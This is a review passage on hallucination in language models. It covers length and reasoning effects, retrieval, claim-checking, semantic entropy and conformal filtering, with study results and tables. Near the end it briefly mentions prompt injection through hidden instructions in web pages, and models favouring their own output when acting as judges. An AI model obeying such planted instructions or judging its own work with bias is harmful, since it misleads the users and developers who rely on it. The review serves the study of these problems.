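Longer answers contain more false claims, both in number and as a share of all their claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They found support for 94.5% of the claims in versions of about 100 words and 90.5% in versions of about 500. If the longer versions make five times as many claims, they contain nearly nine times as many unsupported ones.

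One experiment tested whether early errors caused later ones by putting a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence of a biography and letting GPT-4o continue. The share of supported claims in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the change. Placing more text before a section on the person's career also made almost no difference.

The amount of text on each topic mattered more. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words each on a person's early life and career, 88.3% of its claims were supported, compared with 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on just one of these topics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts before less certain ones. If so, a length limit reduces errors mainly by letting the model leave out what it knows least well.

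Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found more evidence of compounding in open models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two probabilities rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71.

The title overstates the case against large models. On one test, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of a response, compared with 11% for the 32-billion-parameter model. By the end, the small model's rate had risen by 14% of its starting value, to about 72%, and the large model's by 153%, to about 28%. The large model was still much more reliable.

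Errors could cluster even if none caused another, because neighboring claims often concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened after the first error, adjusting the model's token probabilities wherever they differed sharply from a stronger model's. This removed 35–74% of the later unsupported claims. The later errors were evidently avoidable, but a decoding rule alone couldn't achieve the same result because the method needs the stronger model's probabilities.

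The two studies used different models and may also have captured different kinds of error. A biography can continue normally after a wrong birth date, but a false claim that a number isn't prime needs a false factor to support it.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before an answer helps most when the model has stored a fact but can't recall it directly. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of such facts by reasoning, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

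Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) observed both effects in Qwen3 models on trivia questions. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, errors about what a supplied context showed fell from 3.7% to 1.7%, but errors on questions about cause and effect rose from 20.1% to 25.2%.

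Reasoning models can also be less accurate in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that 38.3% of the claims by the reasoning model QwQ-32B were correct, compared with 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The two models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models without search access. More reasoning usually improved accuracy little or not at all. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

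Much of the change came from whether the model chose to answer. On SimpleQA, 95% of the errors gpt-oss-20b added with more reasoning were on questions it had declined with less. In one case, it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure". Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but it abstained in 93% of the cases where it avoided an earlier error. More reasoning can also raise errors in one test and lower them in another for the same model. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, found that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

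Zhao and colleagues also prove that reasoning can't add information about an answer that the model doesn't already contain. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m,

counting abstentions as errors. With no information, the minimum is 88% for 365 birthdays and 50% for four seasons, and the formula gives no useful limit for two halves of the year. Guessing would actually be wrong 99.7%, 75% and 50% of the time, so the bound is loose.

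Additional reasoning helps more when the model can obtain new information. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool for a set of difficult research questions, additional reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, additional reasoning left accuracy the same and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

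## Retrieval, checking and withheld answers: what they remove and what remains

The search tool helped GPT-5 mini because it supplied facts that more reasoning could not produce. Developers can also test a model's answers and remove the parts that fail, without adding to its knowledge. All these remedies work while the model is in use and don't change its weights.

### Retrieval and web search

Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it answers. It starts with a question and a collection of text, such as a company's files or the web. A typical system works as follows:

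1. The model turns the question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns the passages that match best.
3. The software adds these passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer based on them, often with citations.

Retrieval gives a model facts from outside its weights, so the memory limit doesn't apply to them, but the model can still write anything it could have written before. A developer can limit the output by accepting only word-for-word quotations, which software can check against the source. Every accepted quotation then appears in the source, but it may not answer the question, and the source may be wrong.

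Search works very well for short facts that many websites state. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. An estimated 3% of those questions are faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement.

The procedure fails if the source never reaches the model. File uploads can fail without warning, and an assistant may then describe a document it hasn't received. In OpenAI's own tests, its older model o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*). As a simple safeguard, the software can report which files the model received.

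Retrieval also fails if the source is wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' test with a corrupted database. A model can also find the right source but misreport it. This error is the hardest for a reader to notice, because the citation looks correct.

### HalluHard with and without search

Fan and colleagues designed their test to catch such misreporting. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

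The grading program splits each answer into single claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist, its details are wrong, or it doesn't support the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time.

For programming, the grader judges each response as a whole and fails it if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function. The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced both models.

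| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

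The test counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong paper to it, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The rates without search therefore do not mean that most of what these models wrote was false. They measure whether the cited papers support the claims, which is a stricter standard than truth but the one a reader needs for checking a claim.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the references themselves were wrong. Subtracting these rates from the totals gives the share of claims that cited a real work that didn't support them.

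| Model | Missing or wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references in both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. In Opus 4.5, it also halved the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them. That share barely changed in GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its improvement came from finding real papers.

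The sources may explain part of this difference. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Opus 4.5 more often cited encyclopedic pages, which it could read in full. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that has only the abstract has to fill in the details of the method from memory or leave them out.

Even in the best configuration, about 30% of the claims on research questions lacked support. The grader samples at most five claims from each response, so the figures don't show whether search made the models leave out useful material. But with search, the share of sampled claims that had support rose from 16% to 70% in Opus 4.5, so caution alone doesn't explain the drop in errors.

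On the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates also rose over the conversation, and 3–20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later.

Programming showed the opposite trend. Those conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function. Fan and colleagues suggest that narrower problems leave less room for invention. This favors limiting a task, although later turns also give the model working code to build on.

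In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models 350 short questions without requiring citations. Some questions were about obscure artworks and papers, and others were about invented ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items but give false answers about obscure ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a refusal. It also suggests that a system should search even when the model recognizes a subject, since the model may not detect that it lacks the details.

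### Checking each claim against a source

A developer could run a grader like HalluHard's before the user sees the answer and delete every claim that fails. This adds information, because the checker reads sources that the model may not have seen, and it limits the output to claims that the checker has confirmed.

The procedure of Fan and colleagues starts with a written answer and has four steps:

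1. A language model extracts the claims that someone could check, along with their citations.
2. A planner writes a search query, collects five possible sources and decides whether they are enough. If not, it searches again, up to five times.
3. The software downloads the most promising pages and PDF files and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. Another model call judges whether the reference is real and whether the text supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web on its own takes over.

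Each step can introduce an error. The extractor can miss a claim or take it out of context, the planner can stop too early, and the selected passages can leave out the relevant sentence.

An earlier checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), runs five searches per claim but uses only the short snippets on the results page rather than the full pages. It can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet contains similar words.

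Fan and colleagues compared their new checker and SAFE with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. When judging whether a source supported a claim, the new checker agreed with the students' joint verdict 87.9% of the time and SAFE agreed 81.8% of the time. The two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement reflects claims that are hard to judge. The new checker matched the students 97.0% of the time on the easier question of whether a reference exists.

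The agreement rate gives a rough idea of what such a checker would remove. The table shows what would happen if the checker judged 87.9% of true claims and 87.9% of false claims correctly, and the developer deleted every claim it rejected. Each row starts with 100 claims.

| False claims at the start | False claims left | True claims left | True claims lost | Share false afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
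| 10 | 1 | 79 | 11 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 62 | 8 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 7 | 35 | 5 | 17.1% |

In the first row, the checker deletes more true claims than false ones. Losing those true claims may still be worthwhile in a medical summary, but it would make a casual answer worse. In the last row, one surviving claim in six is false, even though the checker is just as accurate. When the starting answer is more accurate, a smaller share of the claims left after checking is false, so retrieval and checking work best together.

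The problem is worse when errors are very rare. In an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, described an audit of references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. His team had to check more than 97 million references and considered false alarms its biggest technical problem. If a checker wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand, it would raise about 97,000 false alarms. Even at the highest rate of invented references in the audit, 2.5 million papers would contain only about 14,000 invented references. The team therefore screened the references in several stages, one of which used a language model, and had independent human reviewers check the results. Topaz put the final accuracy at 91%.

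### Semantic entropy

Software can't check a model's answer against sources if the correct answer isn't written down anywhere the software can reach. Semantic entropy is a method that instead uses the model's own answers to find signs of guessing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change from one attempt to the next.

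The only input is the question. The software asks the model several times at a temperature above zero, then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "She was born in 1932" and "Her birth year is 1932" form one group. "In October" and "in autumn" don't, because October implies autumn in the northern hemisphere but autumn doesn't imply October. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

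semantic entropy = −(the sum of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ over all groups).

Suppose a model answers ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1930. The entropy is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers meant 1932, the entropy would be 0 bits, however differently the model had worded them. Ten different years would give 3.32 bits. The developer sets a threshold, such as 1 bit, and withholds the answer if the entropy is higher.

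The measure is useful because it groups answers by meaning. Without grouping, ten phrasings of the same correct year would look as uncertain as ten different years. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one in about 79% of random pairs. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, did so in about 69%.

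The method can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently. In the earlier example, where a calibrated model repeats a myth 80% of the time, the entropy is only 0.72 bits. When the model gives a true answer 60% of the time and a single alternative otherwise, the entropy is 0.97 bits, so a threshold of 0.8 bits would withhold the true answer but allow the myth.

Post-training can make a model overconfident, so that it gives nearly the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right. Checks that compare repeated answers can then miss more errors. Raising the temperature restores some variety but doesn't show which answers are well supported.

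Short lists of possible answers also weaken the check. Suppose a model guesses at random and the software withholds the answer if two attempts disagree. The two guesses agree 0.3% of the time with 365 dates to choose from, 25% with four options and 50% with two. Some matching guesses are correct, so the chance that a wrong one gets through is about 0.3% for a birthday, 19% for a season and 25% for a half of the year. More attempts would catch most of these guesses, but guessing is easier to detect when there are more possible answers.

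In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a two-attempt version of this safeguard. All four models lost some correct answers, and about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors were consistent enough to pass.

Semantic entropy limits the output by withholding answers, so the user gets either the model's original answer or none. It adds no information about the world. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 more checks.

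### Dropping claims until an error rate holds

A threshold of 1 bit is arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold from data so that the error rate stays below a level the developer chooses. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University applied it to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

The inputs are a set of n sample questions, the model's responses to them, and an accepted error rate α. The developer then takes these steps:

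1. Split each sample response into claims, and have people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example the share of repeated attempts that support it.
3. For each response, note the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none.
4. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest. The threshold is the number at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
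5. In every new response, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose there are nine sample responses, and the highest scores of their false claims are 0, 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.85. For α = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62. If a new response has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.30, the software keeps the first three.

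The guarantee is that, after filtering, a new response has a probability of at least 1 − α, or 80% here, of containing no false claims. If we also knew the highest score given to a false claim in the new response, we would have ten numbers. As long as the new question is no different in kind from the other nine, its number is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, from lowest to highest. A false claim survives only if that number is above the eighth of the original nine, so that it ranks ninth or tenth, and the chance of this is 2/10.

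This argument works for any model and any scoring method, even a bad one. It assumes that the sample questions and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. The assumption fails if a developer sets the threshold on questions about famous people and users then ask about local politicians. It also fails if the sample questions date from last year and users ask about more recent events.

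The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a user with an obscure question can get much less protection than the average suggests. For example, if three quarters of the questions concern familiar subjects and filtered answers to them are free of errors 95% of the time, the average is still 80% when answers to the other quarter are free of errors only 35% of the time.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, but the filter then discards more true claims. Suppose each response has ten claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. Without filtering, only 35% of responses are entirely true. If the scores carry no information, raising that to 80% means keeping only about two claims per response, which discards about seven of the nine true claims in an average response. If the scores separated true from false perfectly, the filter could remove only the false claims.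 An empty response also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto obtained correctness guarantees of 80–90% on factual questions and math problems while keeping most of the original output. But deleting one step from a chain of reasoning can leave later steps unsupported. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore keep a step only if they also keep the steps it depends on. On math problems, they reached 90% factuality by this stricter standard and retained at least 80% of the claims.

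Like semantic entropy, the filter only limits the output, so it can remove a false claim but can't replace it with the true one. Giving the model better information leaves the filter less to remove. If retrieval lowered the chance that each claim is false from 10% to 1%, about 90% of responses with ten claims would be entirely true, so a target of 80% would require no deletions.

### Fewer invented references, but persistent errors in detail

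Invented references were once the best-known kind of hallucination, but the strongest models now rarely produce them. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 finding that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

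Queen and Zou compare the size of each effect in current models with its size in the original paper. They call a finding "expired" if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Twenty-two of the 50 findings had expired, including the one on fake citations. A rate that started at 55% would count as expired at 11%, so the label doesn't mean that a problem is gone. The evidence is stronger for citations, since Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the study's results as showing that the rate of fake citations in the leading models is at or close to zero.

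Another 17 findings, including invented package names, hallucinations in specialized subjects and the reversal curse, had weakened without disappearing. HalluHard also found its highest hallucination rates in specialized subjects. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear on many websites, while the details of a paper's method or a function's behavior often appear only in the full source. A model can thus learn to name real papers long before it can describe them reliably.

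The improvement hasn't yet shown up in the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints, and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. These were especially common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance and in papers by small teams of early-career researchers. Preprint server moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

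In the biomedical audit that 林 describes, invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. These figures are consistent with Queen and Zou. The number of invented references per paper can keep rising while the rate per citation falls in the newest models, because papers often appear months after they are written, many authors use weaker models than the best available, and more authors now use AI.

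Topaz started the audit after an AI tool added a fake reference to a commentary he was revising. He studies AI and had checked every citation, but he missed the fake one, which a journal editor caught. Software that looks up each reference before submission would catch most fake references, and Topaz recommends that journals require this check before peer review. The software would not catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain.

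Queen and Zou also found that models have largely stopped overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, a weakness that made retrieval less reliable in older models. Models have become less vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions, but the risk remains whenever a system searches the open web. Their tendency to prefer their own output when they act as judges has grown stronger, so a developer who uses a model to check claims should choose a different model from the one that wrote them.
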